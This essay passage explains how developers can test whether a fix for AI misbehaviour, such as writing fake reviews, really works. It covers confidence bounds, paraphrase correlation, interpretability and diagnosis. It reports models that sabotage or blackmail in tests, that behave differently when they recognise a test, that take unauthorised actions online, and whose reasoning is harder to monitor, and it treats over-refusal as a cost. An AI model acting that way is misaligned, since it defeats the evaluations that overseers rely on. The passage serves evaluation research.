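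The developers should also test the grader. They can give it known failures, blank responses and blanket refusals to see how it scores them. People should then check a random sample of the responses it passed. The sample should come from the fixed model, because training may have changed what the failures look like. The grader also shouldn't be the model that selected the training responses, since any mistake in its judgment would affect both the fix and the score. Lynch and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals don't account for errors by GPT-5.5, which graded the transcripts.

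Some responses will remain in dispute, such as one in which the model writes three "sample reviews" and tells the owner to replace them with real ones. If 20 of 400 responses are disputed and the rest clearly pass, the failure rate is between 0% and 5%, and the developers should report that range.

Developers already report several of these steps. Kutasov and colleagues describe what they call a standard process at Anthropic:

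1. Researchers suggest possible causes of the behavior.
2. They test those causes with experiments, for instance by training with and without a suspect part of the data.
3. They develop a fix that improves results on a held-out evaluation.
4. They apply it to a full-scale training run and watch for unexpected effects as well as the expected improvement.

They also warn that Claude Opus 4.5's 0% misbehavior rate on these tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues published the transcripts of all 240 runs of their sabotage scenario so that outsiders can check the grading. Anthropic reports its models' refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved AI included a version trained on bad examples as a control.

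### Reading a mixed result

Suppose the tests of the fake-review fix give these invented results:

| Measure | Unfixed model | Fixed model | Unfixed model told to refuse anything about reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes fakes: 40 exposing prompts | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Writes fakes: paraphrases of those prompts | 60% | 5% | 4% |
| Writes fakes: new scenarios | 60% | 45% | 55% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 2% | 30% | 35% |

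The fix prevented only a quarter of the failures on new scenarios, but if the developers had tested only the exposing prompts and paraphrases, they would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The crude instruction did about as well as the fix on those prompts and paraphrases, so the fix's improvement there could have come entirely from teaching the model to avoid the subject. On new scenarios, however, the fix lowered the failure rate by 15 percentage points, compared with only 5 for the instruction, so the retraining may also have taught the model something that carries over to them.

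Refusals matter more than the table suggests if most requests are honest. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests about reviews and testimonials ask for fakes. The fix would prevent about 30 fakes if those 50 all resembled the exposing prompts, and about 8 if they resembled the new scenarios. It would also add about 266 refusals of harmless requests.

Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm a fake review does. Developers might accept it for a while if the model had been helping people make weapons, but for fake reviews I would send the fix back.

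### What zero failures can show

Even a score of 0% leaves room for failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 trials, the bound is 1%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time.

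A test with few runs puts only a loose upper bound on how often a model misbehaves. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, none of ten models secretly interfered in 20 runs each. For any one of those models, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of interference is about 14%. For the average rate across all ten, with 200 runs in total, it is about 1.5%.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound after 300 clean trials doubles to 2%.

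More importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of situation tested. Running each of the 40 exposing prompts ten times gives 400 trials and a bound of 3/400, which is less than 1%. But that bound covers only those 40 prompts, which the developers chose because of past failures and then used for training. It doesn't limit the failure rate for patients' stories.

Paraphrases have a similar weakness because rewordings of the same request tend to pass or fail together. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 rewordings of each of ten requests, and the rewordings of each request either all pass or all fail. If the model still fails on 10% of the requests that users might make, all ten in the test will pass about 35% of the time, however many rewordings the developers try. The test has only ten independent trials, so the bound on the failure rate is about 26% instead of 1%.

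Real paraphrases fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here, m is the number of rewordings per request and ρ is the correlation between the results for two rewordings of the same request. With 30 rewordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 15%. Adding ten new kinds of request would lower the bound far more than adding 300 rewordings of the same requests.

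### Looking inside the model

A developer can often recognize a special case such as Patch A by reading the code, but nobody can read a retrained model's weights that way. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team had aimed for a full explanation of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. As of December 2026, the team prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from full explanation a year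 earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one of these translation tools. It uses two copies of the model. One turns a snapshot of internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the numbers. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model had recognized a test without mentioning it.

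Developers could use such tools to see whether a fixed model recognizes the held-out scenarios as tests. They could also adjust the model's internal activity during those tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If a fixed model's failures returned after a similar adjustment, its good results probably depended on recognizing the test. Outside testers can do this only with access to the model's internals.

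Reading a model's written reasoning is easier but may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

For now, internal evidence is probably most useful for choosing new scenarios to test. For example, if the model appears in a description to treat a clinic's fake patient stories as ordinary marketing, that would be a good reason to test more requests from clinics.

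### Whether a pass confirms the diagnosis

Developers often base a fix on a theory about the cause. Suppose the developers in the example think the model writes fake reviews because it doesn't take into account that readers will believe them. They retrain it on responses that explain this, and it stops failing on the exposing prompts.

How strongly that result supports the diagnosis depends on a likelihood ratio:

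P(pass | diagnosis right) / P(pass | diagnosis wrong)

Training on examples of good behavior will probably stop the failures on very similar prompts whatever caused them, so passing a test on those prompts is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. Suppose the probability of a pass is 0.95 if the diagnosis is right and 0.90 if it is wrong. A pass multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is right by the ratio of these probabilities, about 1.06, so a developer who was 50% confident in the diagnosis should now be 51% confident. A failure would have been more informative, because it would have multiplied the odds by 0.05/0.10 and lowered the developer's confidence from 50% to 33%.

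A better test is to check a new prediction on which the diagnosis and its rivals disagree. One rival theory is that the model does take the deception into account but has learned to carry out marketing tasks anyway. The developers could take the unfixed model and add a sentence to each prompt saying that the reviews will appear under real customers' names and that readers will believe them. The model should then write far fewer fakes if the diagnosis is right, but the added sentence should make little difference if the rival theory is right. If the probability of a large drop is 0.8 under the diagnosis and 0.2 under the rival theory, the likelihood ratio is 4, and seeing such a drop would raise the developers' confidence in the diagnosis from 50% to 80%.

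The probability of a pass if the diagnosis is wrong depends on what the rival explanations are, so developers have to name them. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why Claude blackmailed people in the test:

- Anthropic's training in good behavior had accidentally rewarded it.
- It had carried over from other training, such as training for particular skills.
- The safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text.

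They favor the third explanation, partly because behavior improved during later reinforcement learning, even in a model without the extra documents about Claude's constitution. That result counts against the first explanation, since training that rewarded misbehavior should have made the model's behavior worse. It is weaker evidence against the second, because the experiment used only tasks aimed at making the model less harmful, and training on those would probably have improved its behavior even if skills training had caused the problem.

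The experiment with names is better evidence for the third explanation. Misbehavior was much less common when the scenario called the AI Claude. If Anthropic's training had taught Claude to misbehave, it should have been at least as common.

For a narrow fault, such as a single jailbreak, it is enough that the behavior stops, whatever caused it, because developers can test most of the ways the fault could appear. A broad fault can appear in too many ways to test, so developers need some theory of the cause to predict what will happen in situations they haven't tested.

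Developers also can't always wait for a diagnosis. In August 2026, Anthropic was investigating two cybersecurity incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described changes the company had already made while the analysis continued. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that it could not find a single root cause for some of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning had become less common across Anthropic's released models over time, and the company hypothesizes that updated training was responsible.

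The decline is useful whether or not that hypothesis is right. But if something else caused the decline, Anthropic could unknowingly reverse it in a later model, and would depend on its tests to notice.
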